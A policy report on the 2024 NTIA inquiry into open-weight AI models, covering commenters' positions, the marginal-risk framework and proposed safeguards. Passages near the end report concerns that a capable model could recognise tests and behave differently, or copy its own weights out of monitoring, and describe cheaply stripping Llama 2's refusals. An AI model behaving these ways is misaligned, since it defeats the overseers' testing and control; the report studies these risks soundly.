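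Many well-known open-weight models did not meet this standard. The licenses for Llama 2 and Falcon limited some commercial uses, and Llama 2's terms also banned certain harmful uses. CDT described use restrictions as an emerging practice that reflected safety concerns. GitHub doubted that they worked, arguing that developers often lack the means or motivation to enforce them, that different licenses can conflict, and that malicious users will ignore them. It wanted legislators to decide which uses are unacceptable, rather than leaving this to license terms.

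The definition matters because governments may give "open" models special treatment. The ACLU and its partners feared that companies would use the label to avoid regulation. An employer that screens applicants with an open model can discriminate as easily as one that uses a closed model, so the groups wanted audits in both cases. They also considered developers and deployers jointly responsible, whereas Databricks would have put the duties on deployers.

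The supporters also disagreed about the government's role. Castro wanted the government to "neither penalize nor favor open models". The Open Source Initiative thought it essential that federal policymakers encourage open-source AI as much as possible, although it warned that openness "does not automatically mean ethical, right or just".

Few commenters were as categorical as Databricks about the most advanced systems. GitHub found no case for restricting the kinds of model that existed in March 2024, but suggested that developers consider staged release for models that are a real break from earlier ones. It also asked the government to say which capabilities might count against publishing weights. Hugging Face described fake intimate images of real people as the most serious and pressing risk of new models, and said it removes some harmful models from its site. These were large concessions.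 A developer who pauses to test a new kind of model before publishing it does voluntarily what some advocates of restriction wanted the law to require.

### How large firms can profit from openness

CDT supported openness but admitted that large companies can use open source to strengthen their position, which counts against the competition argument. Its example was Google, which published the code for the Android operating system and for much of its Chrome browser. This helped phone makers such as Samsung compete with Apple, but it also increased Google's power. CDT still thought that Apple and Microsoft would have been more dominant if Google had not published the code.

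The ACLU and its partners explained how something similar could happen in AI. A large company releases a model, and outside developers improve it and build products around it for free. Once enough of them depend on it, the company can stop publishing new versions. Smaller firms can keep the old weights but can't afford to train a successor. GitHub saw a related danger in licenses that let the public improve a model but forbid competitors to use it. Such licenses allow a company to "own" the ecosystem, it said.

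The cloud computing market is a further obstacle. Most AI companies rent their machines from a handful of providers, and the ACLU and its partners noted that the major ones were also developing closed models. These providers can profit when customers run open-weight models on rented machines, but they had no obligation to host rival models and could make them more expensive or less convenient than their own. Hugging Face would reply that smaller models can run on a customer's own hardware, but that doesn't help a startup that needs a large model for a million users.

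Mozilla welcomed NTIA's report in July 2024. Its *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* acknowledged that open-weight models alone could not bring about lasting competition, but maintained that openness could contribute to a solution. Mozilla was still worried in 2025, when it told the White House that "a handful of dominant tech companies" were in a position to control major AI systems.

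The competition argument is therefore strongest when limited to customer choice. Publishing weights gives customers more models to choose from and makes it easier to leave a supplier. It has much less effect on who owns the data centers, and these benefits depend on whether companies that can afford to train large models keep giving them away.

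## What the largest AI developers asked for

Only a few companies can afford to train the largest models, so the supply of large open-weight models depends on their decisions. Four of them commented: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. None asked the government to ban open release or thought developers should publish every model.

Anthropic's position is unknown. NTIA does not cite a comment from the company, and the Open Source Initiative does not list one, but most comments in the docket appear in neither source, so Anthropic may have filed one.

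The four companies had different products to protect in March 2024. OpenAI (2024) reminded NTIA that it had published the weights of models such as the speech recognizer Whisper, but it sold GPT-4 only as a service. Google's *Response to Request for Comment* (2024) described the company as one of only a handful to have released both leading closed models (Gemini) and open-weight ones (Gemma). Microsoft (2024) pointed to its small open-weight model Phi-2, but it had invested billions in OpenAI and sold access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service. Meta (2024) defended Llama 2, which it gave away while earning nearly all its money from advertising.

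Each company recommended rules it could follow without changing its business, perhaps because its views on risk had also shaped what it sold. Several also conceded points that went against their commercial interests.

| Company | Should open release continue at the frontier? | Who decides that a model is too dangerous? | What testing comes first? | What should the government do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
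| OpenAI | Yes, if the developer has dealt with any severe risk | The developer | Tests for catastrophic risk, but only for very expensive models | Help develop better tests and keep the approach voluntary |
| Google | Not for some future models | The developer, within limits agreed with government and others | Stricter tests than for closed models | Define unacceptable risks, and be cautious about restrictions until then |
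| Microsoft | Yes, in phases where wide distribution adds risk | The developer, with agencies defining weapons-related dangers | An assessment of marginal risk | Issue voluntary guidance and use its purchasing power |
| Meta | Usually | The developer, case by case | Tests that suit the model, with no required benchmarks yet | Minimize restrictions and fund common standards |

### Open release at the frontier

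Google asked for the most caution. It expected some future models to justify a "strong presumption against making their weights openly available", particularly models skilled at deception, hacking or copying themselves. Google saw no such immediate danger in the open models of 2024. It suggested that developers might first have to offer their most capable models through an API for an extended period, and publish the weights only if no major safety incidents occurred.

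A trial like this would expose problems that ordinary customers run into. It would reveal less about what a criminal could do with the weights, because API customers can't remove safeguards as thoroughly. Google didn't say how long the trial should last, and a long one would keep open models well behind the closed models that Google sells.

Google made a better argument, that a model's abilities can grow after its release. It cited a survey by Tom Davidson and colleagues of ways to improve a finished model, such as better prompting or software that lets several copies work together. Most of these methods raised test scores more than using five times as much training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. When a model becomes more dangerous in this way, its developer can add restrictions only if it has kept the weights private.

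Meta rejected any fixed rule about which models to publish, arguing that such rules soon go out of date. It did accept that some models should stay private, and cited two it had withheld. Audiobox generates speech and could help people impersonate others, and the other model reconstructs images from brain activity. For highly advanced and novel models, Meta suggested giving researchers access first. It had done this with the original LLaMA, whose weights leaked within about a week, so the method may delay public access for much less time than the developer intends.

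Meta also cited estimates that training a single large language model would cost more than $1 billion within a few years, and said that publishing such a model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all".

OpenAI wanted an American industry with both open and closed models. It argued for keeping a dangerous model closed mainly to gain time, because it expected the abilities of the best models to spread widely eventually, whatever any one developer did. It said a developer that finds a severe risk should warn the people who run critical infrastructure, or limit access for a while, so that they can prepare. OpenAI compared this to security researchers keeping a software flaw secret until someone has fixed it. Some of the preparation, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would not involve AI. The plan is sensible if the defenses can be ready in time, but OpenAI didn't say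 what a developer should do if they can't.

For most risks, Microsoft favored releasing a model in phases, so that the developer could find problems while few people had it. But if a model could really help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, Microsoft argued, the harm might be so large that the number of people with access would hardly change what the government should do. This argument implies that a closed model with the same ability would also need government controls.

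### Who decides that a model is too dangerous

In practice, all four companies left this decision with the developer for now, but differed in how much authority they would later give to others.

Google wanted governments and civil society to help set the limits, "not … labs alone", and said the US government had a crucial role where weapons were concerned. Experts would first work out how an attacker might cause harm, then identify the abilities that would make the attack possible and set a threshold for each ability. A model that crossed a threshold would need more testing or better security, and above some thresholds developers should not share the weights at all. In a footnote, however, Google urged the Commerce Department to be cautious about restrictions until these definitions were more precise, and said it expected developers to weigh the risks and benefits themselves in the meantime.

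Microsoft suggested that the Department of Energy, for example, could define which nuclear abilities were dangerous, and that a model with those abilities might need a license or face export limits. It added that the license could apply to the computers running the model, which was a concession because Microsoft rents out computers for AI.

OpenAI offered its own Preparedness Framework as an example. Under this policy, it rated each model's risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, and would deploy a model only if the risk was Medium or below after safeguards. The policy works less well for open weights, as OpenAI partly acknowledged. If only a filter on the company's servers lowers a model's risk from High to Medium, publishing the weights would raise it back to High.

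Meta insisted that developers should continue to decide what to release. It hoped common standards would guide those decisions, and it wanted legal duties to focus on how people use a model. Google, like Databricks, wanted liability to fall mainly on whoever is closest to the end user, though it said developers should still have to follow good safety practices. Under that approach, a developer that made a bad decision about releasing a model would often not be liable for the harm.

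### Testing before release

Google said its staff tested Gemma by fine-tuning it to behave as badly as possible, then measuring how close it came to dangerous abilities in areas such as weapons, hacking and copying itself without human help. They found nothing of concern, which is not very surprising, since the Gemma models had only 2 and 7 billion parameters and fell below the size threshold in NTIA's inquiry. Google said it held Gemma to a higher standard than its closed models because it would have fewer ways to fix problems after release.

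OpenAI also wanted developers to test versions of their models that a malicious user might create. But it expected tests for catastrophic risk only from developers whose models cost "hundreds of millions of dollars or more". It argued that such tests could use up a substantial part of a small developer's budget, and that cheaper models were much less likely to be dangerous.

This threshold would have covered very few models. Stanford HAI estimated that even the computing for GPT-4 cost less. The estimate leaves out salaries and other expenses, but probably no open-weight model of the time came close to the threshold. The exemption helped OpenAI's smaller competitors, so it does not look like an attempt to burden them.

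The other companies gave reasons to doubt that a model's cost reliably indicates how dangerous it is. Microsoft noted that Phi-2 could outperform much larger models. Google warned that a small specialized model might be riskier in its own field than a large general one, and Meta rejected training compute as a lasting measure of risk. A cost threshold protects small developers from expensive paperwork, but a cheap model trained on dangerous biological data could fall below it.

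Meta described doing more testing than it wanted the government to require. More than 350 people had red-teamed Llama 2, trying to make the model misbehave so that Meta could fix the problems. Their topics included criminal planning and human trafficking, and Meta tested separately whether the model could help people produce weapons. Over 2,500 people tested models from Meta and other companies at a hacking convention in Las Vegas in 2023.

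Meta nonetheless said it was too early to require particular benchmarks, because experts didn't yet agree on how to measure many of the risks and required tests might be unreliable and soon out of date. But Meta also said it knew of no technique for regaining control of published weights that would stop a capable opponent. That makes testing before release the main chance to prevent a mistake, and without common tests, outsiders can't easily judge whether a developer did enough.

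Microsoft mentioned WMDP, a benchmark that checks for knowledge useful in making weapons, and a method for making a model "unlearn" such knowledge before release. It also cautioned that testing a model alone does not show how the finished product will behave, since the product may have filters and other protections. That is a good reason not to overreact to one bad score on a closed model, but it is less reassuring for open-weight models, because users can run them without those protections.

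### What the government should do

The four companies agreed most about research. All wanted the government to help develop better tests and supported the work of the AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce Department agency. This was easy to support because better tests would be useful under almost any policy and would not yet require any company to change its products.

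Microsoft suggested the most ways to influence developers without regulating them directly. It proposed that federal agencies buy only AI systems that met safety requirements, just as they had begun to buy only secure software. It also proposed that the government prohibit harmful uses, such as making fake intimate images of people without their consent, and regulate high-risk uses the same way for open and closed models.

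Microsoft also noticed a problem with licenses. US export rules generally don't cover "published" technology, meaning technology that is freely available without limits on its distribution. A model whose license forbids harmful uses might not qualify. Developers who tried to prevent misuse could then face export controls that developers who allowed every use would avoid. By the same reasoning, the problem could have affected Gemma and Llama 2, which both prohibited certain uses.

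Meta was the most worried about what the government might do. When NTIA asked which risks were the most severe, Meta said the worst would be the United States restricting open models while other countries kept developing them. It pointed to strong models from China and the United Arab Emirates and, like Castro, expected other countries to fill the gap. This argument doesn't address how much harm someone might do with a future American model.

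Meta suggested that NTIA recommend bipartisan federal legislation based on common standards, partly so that companies wouldn't face different rules in each state. It also wanted the government to protect American companies from unfair treatment abroad, which concerned Meta's business much more than the safety of open weights.

### The hackers who used OpenAI's models

As its main example of the advantages of closed models, OpenAI described how it had recently worked with Microsoft to find several state-linked groups using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks, and had disrupted their operations. OpenAI told NTIA that this would have been impossible if the weights had been public, because the groups could have run the models on their own hardware instead of through OpenAI's services.

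OpenAI had first announced the case in February 2024, naming five groups, two linked to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used its models for tasks such as translating documents and finding errors in code. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 gave attackers only limited help beyond what existing tools offered.

The case shows that a company running a model on its own servers can sometimes detect hackers and cut them off, but it's unclear how much harm this prevented. The groups might have opened new accounts, switched to another company's model or gone back to working without AI. OpenAI thought they were getting little help from its models, so losing access may not have mattered much to them.

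NTIA instead inferred that adversaries might keep using closed models, because the hackers had done so even though open ones were available. This suggests that attackers may choose a model that works better or is easier to use over one that offers them more privacy.

But OpenAI could see only the hackers who used its services, not those who ran Llama 2 on their own machines, so the case can't show what share of hackers preferred closed models. NTIA noted elsewhere in its report that Llama 2 may have helped attackers obtain people's login credentials.

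The hackers also made their choice when the best closed models were clearly better than the open ones. If an open-weight model were as good, a group that OpenAI had already caught once would have an obvious reason to switch. The two arguments are therefore compatible, because monitoring is useful while attackers want capabilities that only closed models have, and becomes less useful as open models catch up.

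Meta separately objected to relying on the developer's oversight, arguing that attackers who find a weakness in a closed model won't report it and that few outsiders can study the model well enough to find it first. That is a reason to give independent researchers more access, but OpenAI still had the advantage in this case of being able to close the accounts.

### What the companies released later

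On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It released them under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that doesn't prohibit particular uses. That January, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open source.

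The gpt-oss release was consistent with what OpenAI had told NTIA. OpenAI tested deliberately harmful versions of the larger model before the release, and two days after it launched the more capable GPT-5 as a closed model. OpenAI can't close the account of a hacker who runs gpt-oss privately, but it evidently found that acceptable for these two models. Its example from 2024 is therefore a better argument about the most capable models than about open weights in general.

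Google continued to keep Gemini closed and publish smaller Gemma models, but it changed its mind about licenses. In 2024 it had defended Gemma's custom license, which listed prohibited uses, as a way to reduce harm. In April 2026 it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Microsoft published the weights of its small Phi-4 model under a similarly permissive license in January 2025, but it did not release the weights of MAI-1-preview, a larger language model it announced that August.

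Meta's position changed the most. In July 2024, a week before NTIA published its report, Meta released Llama 3.1, which had up to 405 billion parameters. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote then that open release suited Meta because selling access to models wasn't its business. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, but that July Zuckerberg wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it open sourced as AI became more powerful. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence lab, without publishing the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions.

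Meta later kept its new leading model closed, although the government never restricted open models. This didn't break a promise, because Meta had told NTIA that it would decide case by case whether to release models openly and that business reasons could count. But it had also presented American open models as a national interest that government restrictions would endanger.

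## The academic proposal to judge open models by marginal risk

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 20 co-signers, many of them from Stanford and Princeton, asked NTIA to find out, before it recommended any rules, how much open-weight models increase risk relative to closed models or older technologies such as search engines (Stanford HAI, 2024). If a criminal can get the same help from a web search or a closed chatbot, restricting open weights would burden everyone who uses them and prevent very little crime.

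The proposal predated the inquiry. Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues named the same two comparisons in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* in December 2023, and NTIA asked about both in its request for comment. Kapoor and colleagues then worked out a method in their February 2024 paper. Sixteen of the filing's 21 signatories co-wrote that paper.

The signatories wanted federal agencies to assess marginal risk, fund research on it and consider it when buying AI systems. They thought there was too little evidence for NTIA to make a decisive recommendation about the risks of open models. They made exceptions for sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented, where they considered the marginal risk significant. Even there, they suspected that the best interventions were downstream of the weights, such as tracing how people use the models.

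### The six steps, applied to fake intimate images

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their framework from threat modeling, a method that computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. It covers one kind of misuse at a time. They applied it to sexual images of real people that someone has altered or generated without consent:

1. **Identify the threat.** Individuals and online groups, on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, make images of people they know and of public figures.
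2. **Describe the existing risk, without open models.** People have long used Photoshop for this. One Telegram bot, which relied on older and simpler AI techniques, produced over 100,000 sexualized images of women.
3. **Describe the existing defenses.** Social media platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit called Stop NCII coordinates takedowns across platforms. Efforts to keep people from getting the software have probably not been enough, because there are many ways to obtain it.
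4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Users can fine-tune an open-weight model to generate images of a particular person. Once they share the result, people without technical skills can use it far more easily than Photoshop. Closed developers can enforce limits on such images, while users easily get around the limits on open models. Several incidents had already harmed people.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend against the new risk.** Many image generators run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so stopping their spread is generally not feasible. Cracking down on models that someone has tailored to make these images is feasible, and so is acting against the images themselves.
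6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Better safeguards on future models would not stop people from misusing the models already available. If large platforms remove the images, people can move to smaller or encrypted ones.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open-weight models posed considerable marginal risk here. They considered the marginal risk low for software that automatically finds security flaws. Attackers already had such tools, defenders could use AI to find and fix the same flaws, and the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models this way.

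It was also unclear whether closed models were safer for this purpose. When the researchers showed ChatGPT and Llama 2 a piece of code with a recently reported flaw, both models found it. A company that runs a closed model could see such a request, but it would struggle to tell whether an attacker or a defender had sent it.

The low rating for security flaws depended on the sixth step's assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense. Anyone applying the rating to later models would have to check those assumptions again.

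The framework makes it easier to see where analysts disagree, but it has no rule for combining the answers from its six steps. Two analysts could agree on every step and still disagree about whether the added risk justified a restriction.

### What earlier studies of misuse had left out

Kapoor and colleagues chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked how well it covered the six steps. Six of the seven studies were incomplete, and four contained no evidence of marginal risk.

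| Misuse | Evidence of marginal risk | What the study lacked or showed |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized scam emails | None | Did not examine whether open models help scammers get past email and operating-system defenses |
| Cyberattacks | None | Did not compare open models with online information or with jailbroken closed models |
| Disinformation | None | Showed that writing became cheaper, but not that the content worked or was cheap to distribute |
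| Biological weapons | None | Did not compare open models with information on the internet |
| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Made little direct comparison with closed models or other technology |
| Fake intimate images | Partial | Linked the growth of these services to open models, but did not compare them with closed models or Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse images | Full | Established how common computer-generated images already were, and covered the remaining steps |

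This does not show that the other six dangers were small. The review included only one study of each, and a study could be included even if it was not designed to compare open models with anything. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that an incomplete assessment was not necessarily flawed. They concluded only that these studies, on their own, could not establish that open models had increased the risk to society.

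The gaps help explain why researchers had been talking past each other. One researcher can show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous viruses, while another shows that the same information is on the internet. Both can be right because they are studying different steps.

The framework also has limits that its designers acknowledged. It does not weigh risks against benefits, so it cannot settle whether a developer should release a model. It covers only known dangers. The paper also set aside scenarios in which AI takes over, which were MIRI's main concern, so a government could complete all six steps for every known misuse without addressing that concern.

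### Who endorsed the idea in endnote 30

To support its statement that commenters generally agreed on marginal risk, NTIA quoted 17 filings in endnote 30 of its report:

- eight from companies and trade associations: Microsoft, Meta, GitHub, Databricks, Holistic AI, BSA, the Consumer Technology Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce;
- five from nonprofits that work on technology policy: CDT, Mozilla, Public Knowledge, the Partnership on AI and New America's Open Technology Institute;
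- four from academic and health groups: Bommasani and his co-signers, the AI Policy and Governance Working Group, the AI Healthcare Working Group and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

NTIA quoted a request that agencies conduct and fund assessments of marginal risk, but wrongly credited it to the AI Policy and Governance Working Group. The quotation matches the second paragraph of the Bommasani filing word for word and does not appear in the Working Group's published comment, *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce (NTIA)* (2024). Bommasani signed both filings, which may explain the error. The Working Group did discuss marginal risk, but it wanted analysts to consider the whole range of access between fully open and fully closed.

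The other commenters quoted here expressed different degrees of support, and agreeing to measure marginal risk did not commit them to a particular policy. The Open Technology Institute (2024) wanted policymakers to focus on defining the marginal risks of more open systems. Databricks had already decided that the benefits "substantially outweigh the marginal risks". BSA wanted the government to consider specific policies only once people understood the marginal risk better. The Johns Hopkins center also cited Kapoor and colleagues, but it wanted the government to prepare export controls.

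Six of the 17 filings, from CDT, GitHub, Meta, Mozilla, the Working Group and Bommasani himself, were also connected to the Kapoor paper's co-authors.

The endnote includes no group that campaigns mainly about catastrophic risks from AI, although NTIA quoted two such groups, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Policy, in other notes. Google, OpenAI, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Stability AI and Thorn are also missing. Their absence doesn't mean they rejected the idea, since NTIA presented the 17 as examples, and Hugging Face had cited the Kapoor paper in its own comment.

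The 17 filings make up about a third of the comments NTIA cited and 5% of all those it received. They show that the idea had wide support among companies and technology policy groups, but they are weak evidence of other commenters' views and no evidence that the safety groups agreed.

### From two baselines to three conditions

Commenters mostly proposed two baselines, closed models and existing technology. Meta, GitHub and Public Knowledge named both. The Johns Hopkins center named only existing technology in the sentence NTIA quoted. CDT added smaller AI models, because they can carry similar risks and would be much harder to control.

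NTIA turned these comparisons into conditions. It counted a risk or benefit as marginal only if it

1. differed in size between open-weight and closed dual-use foundation models;
2. was greater than for non-AI technologies and for AI models outside the definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters; and
3. came from future open-weight models, over and above those already released.

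The first two conditions are close to what commenters had proposed, but NTIA required both. The Bommasani filing had referred to risk relative to closed models *or* existing technology. Suppose an open-weight model and a closed one are equally useful for a fraud that nobody could commit with a search engine. Both add risk compared with the search engine, but the open model's risk isn't marginal under NTIA's first condition, because closing the weights would not reduce it. This is sensible in a report about open weights, although the fraud would still need a remedy.

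The third condition is stricter than the two baselines in the Bommasani filing. NTIA included it because restrictions work best on models that have not been released. The agency said the condition mattered most for policies that restrict availability. Other measures, such as helping victims or removing harmful content, could still be worthwhile when dangerous models are already public.

The marginal risk of fake intimate images depends on what open models are compared with. Open-weight image generators added considerable risk compared with Photoshop and closed models. But people could already download generators that could make these images, and those small enough to run on a phone fell below NTIA's size threshold. Although the images were one of the best-documented harms of early 2024, they were therefore a poor argument for restricting large future models and a better one for acting against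 the images and the people who make them.

The third condition is hard to apply to weapons because researchers mostly study released models, and a future model might be far more helpful than those.

OpenAI made a similar comparison before releasing gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gave extra weight to "differential harm", the change in malicious capabilities relative to existing technology. The open-weight models it used for comparison, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all came from Chinese developers. OpenAI was thus judging its release partly against foreign models, whose publication the US government could not have prevented by restricting American developers.

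### A baseline that rises with every release

Under NTIA's third condition, each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so small increases in risk can compound. If a regulator permitted any open-weight model that raised the risk of an attack by no more than 5% over the models already available, ten successive releases could together raise the risk by 63% without any of them breaking the rule.

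The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a large research review that Bommasani helped write, calls this the "boiling frog" problem. It proposes deciding how much total risk is tolerable before measuring how much each model adds. This approach still uses marginal risk as a measurement but also limits the total.

The severity of the problem depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023, with a world that includes the riskiest models already available. Comparing a model with an ordinary web search uses something close to the first baseline, which stays roughly fixed. Comparing it with the latest closed models or with weights already public uses a baseline that rises as AI improves. AI developers often don't specify which baseline they mean.

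The sharpest criticism comes from *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, which argues that a laboratory with poor security can't excuse the danger of causing a pandemic by pointing to another laboratory that is just as careless. It adds that a developer can make each model's marginal risk look smaller by taking smaller steps between models while keeping the same overall pace.

A reader who disputed the post's arithmetic gave an example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. The first such AI has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The total chance of disaster is about 89%. With only two developers it would be about 86%, so the third adds about three percentage points. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk when the total risk was intolerable.

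In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) think marginal risk is a sensible idea in general but object to using competitors' models as the baseline. They found that at least six large developers referred to such comparisons in their safety policies. OpenAI's policy, for example, allows it to relax a safeguard if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must remain more protective than the rival. Williams and colleagues worry that such policies could let the least careful company set the standard for everyone.

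They also question whether a second dangerous model adds no risk. Misuse would stay the same only if criminals knew about the first model, could easily switch to it and gained nothing from using the two together. These doubts also apply to NTIA's third condition. A new open-weight model that is no more capable than an old one could still add risk if it is better known or easier to run.

A good reply to part of this criticism is that a restriction should be judged by what it would prevent. Withholding one more model prevents little if people can easily use an equally dangerous one, even when releasing the earlier model was a mistake. NTIA also warned that considering marginal risk does not make it wise to release an unsafe open model just because "equally unsafe systems already exist", and wrote that the risks of both open and closed models needed managing.

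The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, notes that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline can lead to "risk creep". The Forum considers the choice between the two baselines an open question.

Some developers now combine the two approaches. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) is a joint project of the Chinese organization Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI. It sets "red lines" for outcomes that are unacceptable whatever other models can do. It also calls for closer scrutiny of open-weight models at lower levels of capability than closed ones, because developers lose most of their controls after release. But Tse, Galeev and colleagues also consider marginal risk. They left loss of control over AI off their list of risks because they found no substantial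 evidence that open release makes it worse.

### Who has to prove what

That omission points to the hardest disagreement, over what to do when evidence is missing. The Bommasani filing put the burden of proof on people who want limits, saying that anyone who claims open models pose unique risks "must show how open models differ" from search engines, Wikipedia, closed models and other sources of danger. The signatories also wanted substantial empirical evidence before the government imposed substantive requirements on developers.

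This standard is hard to meet. Only one of the seven studies in the Kapoor review covered all six steps, and one step requires forecasting how defenses will adapt. The best evidence may also come only after a model is released.

Like the joint letter of 25 March, the filing asked for stronger evidence of risks than of benefits. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the size of the economic benefits was largely undocumented and asked competition regulators to measure it.

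In their defense, the signatories asked the government to fund risk research and consider requiring companies to disclose more information, not simply to wait for proof. They also had reason to fear badly designed rules. If the law made developers liable for everything people did with their models, publishers of open weights would be responsible for users they couldn't see or stop. A developer also can't prove that nobody will ever find a harmful use for a model, so a requirement to prove complete safety would amount to a ban.

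The AI Policy and Governance Working Group proposed a compromise it called "precautionary friction", meaning short delays and tests in proportion to the risk of a release, instead of wholesale restrictions. Its members included Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, both signing in a personal capacity. People with quite different views of open models could evidently accept some delay.

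*Beyond the Binary* (2026) goes further and proposes tiers of release in which openness depends on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. A developer with inconclusive test results would then have to hold back the weights or offer more limited access, whereas the same results would not justify a restriction under the Bommasani filing's standard.

Better evidence would make this choice less important, but it has been slow to arrive. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites the Kapoor paper and still calls it unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

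## The case for safeguards on open release

Some commenters thought the government should not wait for that evidence before asking anything of developers. AI safety and biosecurity groups feared that a future open-weight model would help someone cause a catastrophe, or that people would lose control of it. Child protection, privacy and civil rights groups were more worried about harm AI was already doing. All of them wanted the government to do more than monitor, but they focused on different models and often proposed different measures.

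### Why testing has to come before release

MIRI began its safety argument by conceding that the AI systems of early 2024 were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It expected that to change, and it wanted to set a precedent for later systems that a developer should publish weights only if it can be confident that doing so will not cause significant harm.

The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, and MIRI suggested that other AI systems could do this to protect users' privacy. Publishing the weights ends the monitoring and lets users train away the model's refusals. In *BadLlama* (2023), a study that NTIA cited, Gade and colleagues removed the refusals from a 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its performance. Since nobody can recall published weights, the developer has to find out what the model can do before publishing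 it.

The developer also has to test what other people could make the model do. MIRI therefore wanted evaluators, including some from outside the company, to try to get real help from the model with tasks such as developing a biological weapon, using every feasible improvement, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and extra software built around the model. The developer could treat the model as safe from misuse if the evaluators got no meaningful help and had good reason to think they had drawn out everything it could do. If they got help, the weights should stay private.

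MIRI acknowledged that existing tests of this kind covered a tiny fraction of what a model might do, and that someone could discover a better technique after release. Before training a model, even its developers could not say what it would be able to do, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had called predicting this a "fun guessing game". A more capable model might also recognize a test and behave differently during it. MIRI thought Anthropic's new Claude 3 Opus had already given an early example of this.

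MIRI's largest worry was loss of control, and in particular what it called self-exfiltration, when an AI system copies its own weights to a place where nobody can monitor it. A system might manage this if it were good enough at hacking or at manipulating people. Large developers might eventually learn to contain such a system, but MIRI worried that open release would let smaller or more careless operators run it without the same precautions. It did not think the models of 2024 were likely to be capable of self-exfiltration.

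Researchers were working on two technical ways to address the problem. Hardware-specific models would run only on certain chips, so a copy of the weights would be useless without them. "Self-destructing" models would resist fine-tuning on particular harmful tasks. MIRI considered the second idea promising, but only for models that lack a dangerous ability to begin with, since nobody would need to fine-tune a model to add an ability it already has.

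MIRI's standard would amount to a ban on openly releasing very capable models until the science of testing improved. MIRI wrote that gaining confidence that a model lacks a given ability was "not currently feasible", and that fine-tuning would probably undo any such guarantee. For weaker models, the standard was fairly permissive. MIRI acknowledged that outside researchers learn important things from weights, including how to reduce risks, and counted this in favor of making current models more open. It might well have agreed with Mozilla or Hugging Face about releasing Llama 2, but they disagreed about models that had not been built yet.

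### What each group asked for

Neither MIRI nor any of the safety and biosecurity groups NTIA quoted is on record in the inquiry as wanting a general ban on open-weight models. Some of the many comments NTIA did not cite may have gone further. The recorded requests differ in how strict they are and which models they would cover.

| Commenter | Request | Models it would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | Keep the weights from becoming widely available, and forecast better | High-risk models |
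| MIRI | Publish weights only with confidence that they will do no significant harm | All models in principle, mainly powerful future ones in practice |
| The Future Society | Set risk categories and thresholds, with safeguards that depend on test results | Models that tests place in a "high-risk" or "unacceptable-risk" category |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Prepare export controls without imposing them yet | Open dual-use foundation models with dangerous biological abilities |
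| Anthony Barrett | Begin with limited access, and publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges | Any foundation model whose developer plans to publish the weights |
| Transformative Futures Institute | Offer structured access, for example through programming interfaces | Foundation models in general |

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, came closest to asking for a ban. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) recommended that the government get better at predicting when highly capable AI might arrive, and that it prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Better predictions would support the restriction, because a rule against publishing a model is of little use if it is adopted after the model is released. The rule's strictness would depend almost entirely on the definition of high-risk. A definition that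 covered only models able to help build weapons might not have applied to any model on the market in March 2024.

The forecasts were rough. CAIP used benchmark scores to estimate that open models were about a year and a half behind closed ones. MIRI estimated a lag of roughly two years from a single comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024) suggested that growing costs and secrecy might lengthen the lag.

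The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, wanted test results to determine what a developer must do. It called some risks "unacceptable," which suggests that certain models should not be released at all, but most would face safeguards in proportion to their risk. Under this approach, a small chatbot would not face the same requirements as a model with expert knowledge of weapons. The approach also depends heavily on the tests, which MIRI thought were not yet good enough for this purpose.

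Barrett, a researcher on AI risk, proposed a staged release, which had the widest coverage but was one of the milder measures. It would apply to every developer of a foundation model who planned to make the model downloadable, but it would only delay the download. The developer would first offer the model on its own servers or through some other form of structured access, wait for "a sufficient time period", and publish the weights only once it was confident enough that it was managing the risks.

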